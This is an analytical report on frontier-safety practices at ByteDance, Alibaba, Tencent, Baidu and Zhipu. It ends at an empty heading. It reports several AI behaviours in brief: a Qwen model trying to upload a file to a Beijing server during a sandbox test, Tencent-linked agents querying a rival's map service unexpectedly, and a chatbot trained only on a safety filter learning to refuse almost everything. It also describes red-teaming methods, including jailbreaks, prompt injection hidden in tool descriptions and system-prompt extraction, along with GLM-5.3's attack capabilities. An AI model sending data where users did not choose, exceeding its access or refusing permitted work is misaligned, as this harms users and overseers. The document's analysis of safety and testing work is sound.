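ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) is a long technical report on the model family that Seed offered before the new department existed. It opens with four priorities: understanding images, responding quickly, following complex instructions and helping with code. Seed built its main evaluation framework around scientific discovery, programming, learning from context and real-world tasks. All four parts of the framework measure how useful the model is, and none tests whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, although such a test would examine skill in science and programming.

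Seed clearly could have run more tests. It ran the models on 50 public image benchmarks and 24 video benchmarks, and hired experts to check the questions in a well-known exam for AI models. It may have tested for severe risks privately.

Seed might have thought such tests less urgent because its models were not the best available. It acknowledged that Seed2.0 was considerably behind Claude in coding and behind Google's Gemini in specialised knowledge. A weaker model is less likely to give an attacker help that other models don't already provide. This is a reasonable argument for lighter testing, but it depends on knowing how far behind the model is in dangerous subjects, which general scores indicate only roughly. Seed's models also power products with hundreds of millions of daily users, so even a rare kind of misuse could happen many times.

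### Why ByteDance acted in 2026

Seed's stated reason is mainly about products. It says safety and alignment now determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale, as well as protecting against risk. This makes sense for agents. A chatbot's bad answer may embarrass its maker, but an agent with access to a customer's files or accounts can do damage directly, and customers won't give it that access unless they trust it. 杨 mentions frequent incidents in which agents escaped their limits and caused cyberattacks. On this account, ByteDance acted in 2026 because its models had begun to do work where reliability had commercial value.

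The product argument explains the CBRN part of the department's work much less well, because few customers choose a model for its refusal to help with nerve agents. Government pressure is a more likely reason, although ByteDance has not cited it. Concordia AI's newsletter of 10 September reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology, and AsiaOne connected the announcement with talks between China and the United States on AI safety. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told 证券时报 that the change fitted the government's policy of promoting AI and regulating it at the same time, and that compliance and safety were becoming conditions for deploying the technology. None of this proves that officials asked for the department, and ByteDance may have been planning it for months.

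None of these explanations involves ByteDance becoming able to afford safety work. It could already have paid for a hundred researchers in 2024. Its record is therefore evidence that money is not sufficient for safety work, but not that money is unnecessary, because the company was never short of it.

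## Alibaba: safety research around the Qwen models

Alibaba was publishing safety tools a year before ByteDance created its alignment department, but most of them deal with ordinary harmful content. Its clearest frontier-safety work came with the launch of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, when it said it had removed data on cyberattack skills from the model's training and added training against CBRN misuse. Alibaba does not seem to have published a safety framework or a dangerous-capability evaluation of any Qwen model.

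### Who does the work

According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba has two layers of safety work, one by the Qwen team on the models themselves and the other by a separate security team. The security team includes an AI-governance group that publishes as AAIG. Alibaba doesn't disclose how many people in either layer work on severe risks.

Alibaba also does not seem to have named anyone to lead its safety work, whereas ByteDance named Yan Lin. The best-known person with a link to the company is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, whom the UN appointed to its scientific panel on AI in February 2026. In 2024 Wang signed a declaration calling for global cooperation on AI risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. But he serves on the panel in a personal capacity and has run a government-founded laboratory in Zhejiang since 2023, so his appointment is little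 evidence of how Alibaba tests its models.

### The Qwen3Guard filters

Alibaba's most widely used safety work is probably Qwen3Guard, a family of small models that detect harmful user requests and chatbot answers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions. The "generative" version reads a complete text and writes a verdict. The "stream" version scores each token while another model is still writing, so an operator can stop a harmful answer midway. Both come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and cover 119 languages and dialects. Anyone may use them for free, including in commercial products.

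Qwen3Guard labels a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The third label is for texts that one operator might reasonably allow and another might block. In strict mode, an operator treats controversial texts as unsafe. *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a rival filter, tested Qwen3Guard in this mode.

To find controversial cases, the Qwen team trained strict and lenient classifiers by varying the balance of safe and unsafe examples, then labelled a text controversial if the two kinds classified it differently. The team therefore didn't have to write a rule for every borderline case, but the label depends on Alibaba's own classifiers and may not match what another country's law or customs would treat as borderline.

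Alibaba trained the filters on 1.19 million examples, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares such filters. Nvidia trained NemotronGuard on about 515,000, and Meta trained its first LlamaGuard on about 14,000. Alibaba assembled its examples in-house, so outsiders can't easily check how many concern pathogens or malicious code.

Training the filters would have cost little. If the examples averaged 500 tokens (a guess, for illustration), a single Nvidia H100 chip could train the largest filter on all of them once in less than a day. Producing and labelling the examples probably cost much more, but a startup could easily afford a project like this.

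The Qwen team reports that Qwen3Guard was the most accurate filter overall in its English, Chinese and multilingual tests, for both requests and answers. It measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall (*R*) is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A filter that catches 90% of harmful texts and is right about 80% of those it flags would score about 0.85. This average can hide a serious weakness. If only one harmful text in a thousand concerned nerve agents, a filter could miss all of those with almost no change in its score.

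Qwen3Guard is mostly content-safety work. Its categories include sexual content, self-harm, personal information, copyright and politically sensitive topics. The filters also cover some severe risks, since requests for weapons fall under violence and requests for help with hacking fall under non-violent crime. But bioweapons and knife attacks are in the same category, and the published averages don't show how well the filters handle either. *TRACE* lists Qwen3Guard among the filters that don't let operators define their own risk categories, so an operator worried about dangerous biology could not simply add a category for it.

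Qwen3Guard could count as alignment work because the Qwen team also used the filter to train a chatbot. It did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers so that it produces more of them. When the team rewarded only answers that the filter classified as safe, the chatbot learned to refuse almost everything. The team then also rewarded helpfulness and penalised needless refusals, which largely solved the problem. The same technique could teach a model to withhold instructions for making a pathogen. But this experiment used the filter's general categories to define what was safe, so it is still closer to content safety.

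### Alignment research on the security side

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) at AAIG, the AI-governance group, argued in *Oyster-I* that most safety training assumes a malicious user, although some people who ask dangerous questions are in distress. Someone who mentions self-harm and gets a flat refusal may ask again more insistently or turn to a service with weaker safeguards.

Their remedy draws on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others do. The model estimates how the user is likely to react to a reply and searches for one that is helpful without crossing a safety limit. Duan and colleagues reported that their model, Oyster-I, was the safest open model in their comparison and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on their own test of constructive replies. It also resisted jailbreaks nearly as well as OpenAI's o1.

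This is alignment research in the technical sense, and it may well help vulnerable people. But its main purpose is to improve conversations with people at risk, not to keep a very capable system under control, so it isn't frontier-safety work. The jailbreak tests don't change this, because Duan and colleagues were testing resistance to jailbreaks in general.

AAIG also built its own filter, YuFeng-XGuard, which *PGuard* tested alongside Qwen3Guard. Alibaba has therefore paid for two filters that do much the same job, which a company short of money for safety would be unlikely to do. The second filter's budget could have gone towards a first published test of whether Qwen helps with biological weapons.

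### Whether Ant Group's papers count

Ant Group also publishes on AI safety. Alibaba owns about a third of Ant but doesn't control it, and Ant develops its own models, called Ling.

In early 2026 researchers from Ant and Tsinghua University published a five-layer security framework covering the whole life cycle of OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly in China. Chinese authorities had warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that make OpenClaw leak data, that malicious plugins could attack its users, and that it could misunderstand what a user wanted. Work on preventing such misunderstandings can count as frontier-safety work, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a small example of losing control. Protection against malicious plugins is closer to ordinary software security.

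Ant's papers should not count towards Alibaba's record here. Ant doesn't decide how Alibaba trains Qwen or when Alibaba releases a model, so its research is poor evidence of how carefully Alibaba does either. Alibaba's stake in Ant is also a bad reason to count them. Alibaba once held about 36% of Moonshot, slightly more than its share of Ant, so a rule based on ownership might have credited it with Moonshot's papers too.

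Counting Ant's work as Alibaba's is reasonable if the question is whether wealthy technology groups pay for safety research at all, since the two companies have a common origin and Ant is rich. This would make Alibaba look noticeably stronger on the security of AI agents, but the OpenClaw framework would not fill the gaps in what Alibaba has published about Qwen, such as the lack of published tests for CBRN risks.

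### What Alibaba changed in Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, after a five-day limited preview. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company kept training data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve attack skills. For CBRN risks, Alibaba added dedicated datasets and further measures after the main training, according to AlternativeTo's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max, its most advanced AI model* (2026). Both steps count as frontier-safety work because they target severe misuse of the company's most capable model.

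Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may be harder to defeat than training a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak or some retraining may bring it out. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to supply it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them.

But attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software, and a model that can find them and write good code may work out how to exploit them. Alibaba could measure the effect of filtering the training data by testing whether Qwen4-Max can break into a realistic system without help, and comparing the result with that of a model trained on unfiltered data. It doesn't seem to have published such a test, or one measuring how much the model can help with a biological or chemical weapon. Without these results,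 outsiders can't tell how much safer the filtering made the model.

Alibaba evaluated the model's usefulness in great detail. Its Work360 test covers 721 specialties across 26 broad fields of work, according to *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026). The company also described a 48-hour run in which the model discovered a coolant molecule for computer chips, which experiments later validated. A model that can do original chemistry for two days needs to be tested for its ability to help with chemical weapons.

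### Closed weights and missing reports

Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, which prevents outsiders from removing its safety training. Stan contrasted this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.7-Max was also proprietary, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted. On 3 August 2026, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of the next flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, the following week. The company seems to decide model by model, and it can charge more easily for a model that nobody else can host, so the closed weights are weak evidence that it is concerned about misuse.

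Alibaba also plans to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models. The same data filtering would do the most good in these models, but launch coverage describes the safety measures only for Qwen4-Max.

There is no public sign that Alibaba used the week in August between Qwen3.8-Max's launch and the planned release of its weights to test the model further, as a company would in a staged release before letting anyone download it. When *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covered the model, Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card or disclosed the training data or methods. Businesses deciding whether to run the model themselves had no safety report from Alibaba to consult.

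The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' "misalignment propensity", their tendency to act against what people intend. That tendency is relevant to loss of control, but testing for it doesn't measure what a model could do if someone tried to misuse it. The institute gave Alibaba a failing grade for risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations. Its evidence ended on 3 June 2026, before Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max came out. Others have also tested Qwen. According to ChinAI, a state research institute evaluated nine of the models in July 2025 but kept most of its results anonymous.

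### A file bound for Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Loss-of-control tests are meant to catch this kind of behaviour. Cohere's Nick Frosst said Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). Constantin described the result as rare.

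The result doesn't prove that Alibaba built in a way to take users' data, and Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers. A model trained on many programs that use Alibaba's cloud storage might produce a Beijing address when saving a file. Even if that is the explanation, the model tried to send data somewhere its user had not chosen, which is a good reason to test agents for this behaviour before publishing their weights.

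Stan linked the safety measures in Qwen4-Max to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, and mentioned this test. The test can't be the whole explanation, because the preview of Qwen4-Max came only 16 days after the news of Cohere's result on 26 October. Training a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes much longer than that, so if Alibaba filtered the data for the main training run, it must have decided to do so well before 26 October. Alibaba could have made some of the later adjustments in those 16 days.

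### Alibaba's own account and the missing framework

Alibaba says it builds safety into every stage of a model's life, from design to use. Its *Model Governance* page sets out six principles, including "safety and reliability" and "trustworthiness and controllability". The page also lists banned uses of Qwen, including exploiting children, invading privacy, committing fraud, promoting terrorism, and interfering with power grids, healthcare databases or voting machines. The list doesn't name chemical or biological weapons, though its general ban on causing harm would cover them.

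Alibaba enforces these rules with automated checks, human reviewers and user reports, and it can suspend an account after serious violations. This can work for people who use Qwen through Alibaba's own services, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no account to suspend.

The bans also apply to customers, whereas a safety framework would bind Alibaba itself. It might commit the company not to release a model's weights if tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and it would name the person who makes that decision. The Future of Life Institute, whose survey Alibaba did not answer, found no such framework in July 2026 and urged the company to publish one. It also criticised Alibaba's "complete passivity" in leaving the most extreme risks to the government.

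Alibaba's finances can't explain its missing safety framework, and the timing of its other safety work doesn't follow them either. It released Qwen3Guard in autumn 2025, after its free cash flow had turned negative, and had published less work of this kind in the years when it had more spare cash.

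## Tencent and Baidu: what their safety and security teams publish

Before Tencent published the weights of its Hy4 model in November 2026, its security staff tested whether the model could help with hacking or harmful biology. Alibaba does not seem to have published such tests for any Qwen model. The practice looks new at Tencent. In August, the company released a preview of Hy4 that anyone could download on the first day, and its model card had no safety section. Baidu's February 2026 report on ERNIE 5.0 includes no results from dangerous-capability evaluations.

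### Tencent's laboratories and model team

Two of Tencent's security labs work on AI. Tencent set up Zhuque Lab, which specialises in AI, within its Security Platform Department in 2019. The lab lists research on the security of language models and AI agents, on using AI for security work, and on detecting AI-generated text and images. It has helped Nvidia, Google and Microsoft fix serious flaws in their software. The lab doesn't give its headcount or name its leader on its website, but ten people signed its June 2026 technical report. Xuanwu Lab looks for software flaws more generally, and it worked with Zhipu in 2026.

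Tencent's Hunyuan team builds its models. In December 2025 the company hired Yao Shunyu as chief AI scientist and created departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and a data-computing platform, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개…코딩·에이전트 성능 강화*; none of the three is a safety department.

Some Tencent researchers study alignment. *The Missing Half*, a February 2026 paper from Tsinghua University, Tencent and others, deals with safety risks that arise during a model's training. AI Safety in China lists it among the technical papers in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But Tencent's largest visible effort is in security.

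### A tool for finding flaws in AI systems

Zhuque Lab's best-documented work is AI-Infra-Guard, a free tool that companies can use to attack their own AI systems to find weak points. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing the AI Agent* that an AI agent has four layers, each with its own kind of flaw, and that no single method can find all the flaws.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | How the tool looks for it |
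|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server open to the internet without a password | Compares the server with a list of known programs and flaws |
| Tools the agent can use | A program that lets an attacker run commands | A language model reads the code |
| The agent's behaviour | The agent reveals its confidential instructions | A language model talks to the agent and tries to mislead it |
| The model | The model answers a disguised request for weapon-making instructions | Tries many jailbreaks, and another model judges the answers |

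In the first layer, the tool recognises more than 75 AI programs and checks them against over 1,400 rules about known flaws. Ordinary scanners are designed for version numbers like 2.3.1, but llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, uses build numbers such as b7824. A scanner that can't put these in order may miss a vulnerable version or raise a false alarm, so AI-Infra-Guard converts them first. It also marks each finding as verified, based on the version number, or inferred.

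The second layer includes programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to files, databases and other tools. An attacker can hide instructions in the written description that comes with each tool, which the model trusts. Because fixed rules can't recognise every wording of those instructions, Yang and colleagues write criteria for dangerous tools in ordinary language, and a language model checks the code and descriptions against them. Hidden instructions could also mislead the checking model, so their scanner treats everything it reads as untrusted.

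Some flaws appear only when an agent is running, so the third part of the tool chats with the agent, starting with mild attacks and becoming more aggressive. It follows rules for when to stop because every message costs money. It treats the appearance of a unique string, called a "canary token", as proof that an attack worked.

The fourth part comes closest to frontier-safety work. It disguises harmful requests from sixteen datasets with at least 26 jailbreak techniques, such as putting a request into code, and measures the share of attempts that succeed. Like the tests in Seed's paper, this measures whether a model complies, not how much its answer would help someone cause harm. A model that gives useless instructions for a weapon does badly, although it may be less dangerous than one that refuses but knows the correct method. Someone who has the second model's weights can train the refusal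 away.

Most of AI-Infra-Guard is therefore security work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology makes a similar distinction in its safety benchmark. In February 2026 it added a category for frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. Much of Zhuque Lab's tool would instead fit in the benchmark's older, separate categories of adversarial and application safety. The lab also promotes the tool mainly as a security product. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check* (2025) recommends it to companies that want to find their weaknesses before a security drill or a real attack exposes them.

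### Protecting software and testing a model

Security researchers study how an outsider could break into a system or turn it against its users, while people who test for dangerous capabilities study what harm a user could do with the system when it works as intended. A company could fix every flaw in its servers and still offer a model that helps a customer plan a cyberattack, and poor server security doesn't mean the model is capable enough to help. Server security does even less to prevent misuse of open-weight models, because an attacker can download them and run them elsewhere.

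Safety and security work overlap most in testing how well a model can hack. For this, a developer needs people who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and security laboratories employ such people.

For example, after releasing GLM-5.2, Zhipu worked with more than ten security teams, including Xuanwu, Tsinghua University and the security company Qi'anxin, to search real software for flaws. 吕 reports that after they initially screened the results and removed duplicates, they had 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. The flaws affected operating systems, browser engines and internet protocols, and some could have caused widespread crashes on Android, Windows and macOS. The partners have been reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases so that developers can fix them.

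This work protected the people who use that software. It also gave Zhipu evidence about its models, since an attacker would look for the same flaws. But 吕 doesn't separate the models' findings from those of the human experts, or give Xuanwu's share. Finding a flaw is also only the first step of an attack. A proper dangerous-capability evaluation would give the model a target and measure how far it got without expert help. Zhipu did treat GLM-5.3's hacking skills as a risk, delaying the release of the weights by two weeks and giving early access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

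So by mid-August 2026 Tencent employed people with recent experience of this kind of testing. On 28 August, two weeks after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, Tencent released the Hy4 preview with its weights. The contents list of Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, the document that most developers would read, has entries for benchmarks, known limitations, deployment and fine-tuning, but none for safety. Xuanwu or Zhuque may have tested the model privately.

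The preview had at least one ability that deserved a safety test. Tencent announced that the model had helped improve its own training methods, data and evaluations by proposing approaches, running experiments and learning from the results. The company called this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". The model also made its own computing system 31.8% faster. AI that speeds up its own development is a standard concern in work on loss of control, but Tencent presented it purely as an achievement. Nothing suggests that the model acted outside its engineers' control.

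### What Tencent did differently with Hy4

The finished model came out on 4 November. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reported that Tencent had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a summary of Reuters' coverage, the company left out material on making hacking tools, breaking into other people's systems and probing them for weak points, but kept tasks such as finding and repairing software flaws. Alibaba announced almost the same choice for Qwen4-Max twelve days later. Both approaches share a weakness, because an attacker can also use a model that finds flaws.

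Tencent's security specialists then tested Hy4. They found no sign that it increased the risk of someone hacking software or getting around its protections, and they concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. Both tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, so they count as frontier-safety work. For biology, Tencent seems to have relied on testing rather than on limiting training data. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, links the limits on training data to biological misuse as well, but describes limits only on cybersecurity data.

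Tencent released the Hy4 weights on 20 November, 16 days after the launch, along with fine-tuning resources and a "safety evaluation card", according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Tencent had promised system cards at launch, focused on cybersecurity and biological safety. It had already announced its main findings on the first day, though the delay looks like a staged release. Tencent may have spent the 16 days on further tests, or just on preparing the files and documents.

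The launch coverage leaves out details that affect how reassuring the findings are, such as how many tasks the testers set, what tools the model could use and who checked the results. The most important is whether the testers also retrained the model, because Hy4's licence lets anyone modify it and a hacker could add the attack data that Tencent removed. That wouldn't be easy with a model of 770 billion parameters, but a well-funded group could probably do it. Testing only the released model wouldn't show what it could do after such retraining.

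The results will also go out of date quickly. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 21 November, the Hunyuan team said Hy4 had much room for improvement, especially in the later stages of training. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reported that the team is investing heavily in reinforcement learning and wants to build a much bigger model next. Tencent would have to repeat the hacking and biology tests on that model, but it doesn't appear to have published a safety framework that commits it to doing so.

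### What Baidu reports about ERNIE 5.0

*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), by the ERNIE team that builds Baidu's models, describes a model with about a trillion parameters that handles text, images, audio and video. The team ran the finished model on 21 text tests and 22 tests of image and video understanding, and also tested its speech abilities and how well it generates pictures and video. None of the evaluation sections covers cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

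The report includes two details relevant to safety. Baidu filtered "unsafe content" out of the training data, but the report doesn't define the term, which at a Chinese company may well mean political or sexual material. One row in a table of voice tests also shows that ERNIE 5.0 refused 99.23% of the spoken requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. This is little evidence about severe risks, because plain requests are much easier to refuse than jailbreaks. The test also can't show which model is safer, because all the others in the table scored above 98%, including a version of ERNIE 5.0 that had not yet been through the later training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse.

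The report's main technical idea also raises a safety question. Baidu wanted to get smaller, cheaper models out of one training run, without compressing the big model afterwards. ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it is divided into many parts, called experts, and only a few of them work on each token. During training, Baidu switched off some of the model's layers a quarter of the time, restricted the pool of experts a fifth of the time, and used fewer experts per token a fifth of the time. The model therefore learned to work with parts missing, and a version with only 35.8% of the parameters performed almost as well as the whole.

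So one training run can produce a family of models, and a safety test of the largest doesn't automatically cover the rest. A smaller version might keep most of the largest model's knowledge of chemistry but refuse dangerous requests less reliably. Baidu could check this with little effort by giving each version the same harmful requests.

The report covers the ERNIE team's work, so it is a poor guide to what Baidu's separate security group does. It also dates from February, and Baidu may have tested later models differently.

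### What differs besides money

Tencent earns far more than Baidu, but both could afford a competent testing team, which would cost less than 1% of either company's research budget.

Tencent's models may be closer to the frontier. In the company's own blind test, 163 of its experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks. Channel Insider's *Tencent Hy4 Challenges Chinese AI Rivals With 770B Parameters* reports average scores out of 4 of 2.99 for Hy4, 2.94 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. The lead is tiny and the judges worked for Tencent, but the result suggests Hy4 was roughly level with the best Chinese open-weight models on this kind of work. Baidu acknowledged a "moderate gap" between ERNIE 5.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, ERNIE scored 25.8% and Gemini 37.5%.

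As with ByteDance's Seed2.0, this gap does not justify lighter testing, because Baidu could not safely assume that ERNIE 5.0 was behind in science. The model scored 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, slightly above the 85.7% Baidu reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Timing may explain the difference between Tencent and Baidu better than the companies' character does. The ERNIE report appeared nine months before the finished Hy4, and Tencent's August preview of Hy4 looks much more like Baidu's release than like the finished version. Closeness to the frontier can't explain Tencent's change, because the blind test used the preview.

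Three developments in the ten weeks between the preview and the finished model could each have made Tencent's managers more careful. Fear of AI-assisted hacking was growing, and Zhipu had just shown that a Chinese company could delay releasing its weights. Tencent also had an embarrassing incident in October, when AI agents linked to Tencent Cloud unexpectedly looked up information on Amap, Alibaba's map service, while Tencent was using them to test other developers' models. According to InternetUA, Tencent said that its Hunyuan models were not involved and that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and it promised to control its agents' internet access more closely. However, Tencent must have chosen Hy4's training data before the model was finished, which may have been before the incident. A sudden improvement in Tencent's finances is a much less likely cause, since the company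 could already have paid for the same tests in August.

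## Zhipu: a model held back two weeks for safety tests

In August 2026 Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests because the model was so good at hacking. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The delay came a month after Zhipu's $4 billion share sale, but it probably cost the company very little. Zhipu does not seem to have published any results from the tests.

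### From launch to download

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and began selling access to it. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model before Zhipu released the weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu limited the most sensitive hacking features to security partners it had vetted. In its launch post, Zhipu acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same skills help attackers and defenders, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported.

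Zhipu announced on the evening of 28 August that anyone could download the weights, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, by the Italian technology company Noze, dates the files to 25 August, which would make the delay eleven days. Zhipu may have uploaded the files before it announced them.

The delay seems to have applied only to the larger model. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half as many parameters, before it released the flagship's. Flash is presumably worse at hacking, but by 2 September people had downloaded it about 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the flagship.

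### How the model learned to hack

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for solving them. Zhipu says in its documentation for GLM-5.3 that it added data and practice environments for finding software flaws. It expected the model to get better at finding them, but was surprised by how quickly the model also learned to plan complete attacks, in which one flaw opens the way to the next.

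Zhipu measured this with three public tests. It reports these scores for its two models and for Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find a flaw in source code and prove it by making the program fail | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn real flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
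| ExploitGym | Complete as many of 869 attack tasks as possible, with six hours for each | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. Exploiting flaws is the more dangerous skill, and Zhipu acknowledged that GLM-5.3 had improved most at it.

Zhipu explains in the model card that the ExploitBench score measures how far the model got towards an attack, averaged over 41 tasks. A score of 54.4% therefore doesn't mean that it completed 54.4% of the attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Zhipu's comparison, but when American and British government institutes tested it in July, it didn't manage to run code of its own choice, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks.

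Outside testers have since confirmed the main finding. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result of any openly available model Irregular had tested, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

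In November, Tencent and Alibaba chose to leave material on attacks out of their training data. Zhipu added data about finding flaws and got a model that could attack, which suggests that leaving out attack data may achieve less than the two companies hope. The comparison is imperfect because Zhipu hasn't published the training data, and some of its practice tasks may have rewarded attacks directly.

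### The scores as advertising

Zhipu used the same scores to explain the delay and to promote the model. It lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" as one of two headline features in the model card, the document most people see before downloading, and describes GLM-5.3 as the state of the art on CyberGym. On launch day, Zhipu also introduced a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws.

Publishing such scores can help people who defend software choose a tool that works, and Zhipu presented the model as an "open shield" for them. But attackers can read the scores too. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release immediately also tells people that it is powerful, so the delay would have been useful publicity even if Zhipu had learned nothing from it.

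### What the two weeks changed

Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, and users can train it away. Zhipu acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people used or modified the published model, Axios reported.

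The refusal training was also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported that simple techniques for getting around the model's safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has argued for restricting models like this one, so the result needs independent confirmation. The comparison also favours a closed model, because its developer can run extra filters on its own servers. Still, Fasano and colleagues tested the version that Zhipu released, and two weeks spent strengthening it should have made simple techniques work less often.

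Little is known about what Zhipu did in those two weeks. It called the evaluation comprehensive, but neither the documentation nor the model card lists the tests, gives any results or describes any changes made because of them. Zhipu could have described its safety tests in as much detail as it described the hacking benchmarks in the model card. For CyberGym, for example, the card explains that Zhipu removed the code's version history and blocked most of the internet so that the model could not look up answers.

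The two documents also don't mention biological or chemical weapons. GLM-5.3 answered nearly 92% of the questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test on which Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 scored 86%. Tencent disclosed more when it later released Hy4, announcing findings on both hacking and biology.

Zhipu fixed the release date before it finished the tests. It doesn't seem to have said what result would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic took a more lasting approach by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Registration wouldn't work for a model anyone can download, so to do the same, Zhipu would have had to give up open weights for its flagship. Open weights are a large part of its appeal to developers.

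### A security review for the largest resellers

The licence for GLM-5.3 allows almost any use, including commercial use and modification, with one added condition. A company must pass a Zhipu security review before using the model commercially if it meets two tests:

- It sells other people access to models, in a way that gives them real control over the inputs, the settings or the training data.
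- It and its affiliates had more than $10 billion of revenue in any twelve consecutive months.

Noze notes that the condition does not cover services that only pass requests to a model someone else hosts, or products that build the model into particular features. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

All four Chinese giants are above the threshold, and so are the largest American cloud companies. The review condition makes some sense as a safety measure, because a big cloud company could offer the model to many customers, and Zhipu could require it to screen their requests. But a hacker running the model privately needs no review, and neither does a small hosting company with no safeguards. GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard open-source licence without the condition.

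The clause probably also has a commercial purpose. Alibaba or Tencent could host GLM-5.3 more cheaply than Zhipu can and take its customers, and a review on Zhipu's own terms gives Zhipu bargaining power. A rule meant only for safety would more likely depend on how a company uses the model than on the company's revenue.

### Zhipu's survey answers

Unlike Alibaba, Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey on safety practices. It told the institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning dangers that could threaten humanity's survival, but it had apparently not published one by early December 2026. Neither of its documents on GLM-5.3 mentions such a plan, although the launch of a model that Zhipu considered dangerous was an obvious occasion to do so.

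The documents also don't name anyone responsible for the two-week evaluation or give the number of safety staff. ByteDance has at least named the head of its alignment department. Answering a survey is more open than ignoring it, but promising a plan doesn't show that a company has hired anyone to write it.

### Tsinghua's part in the research

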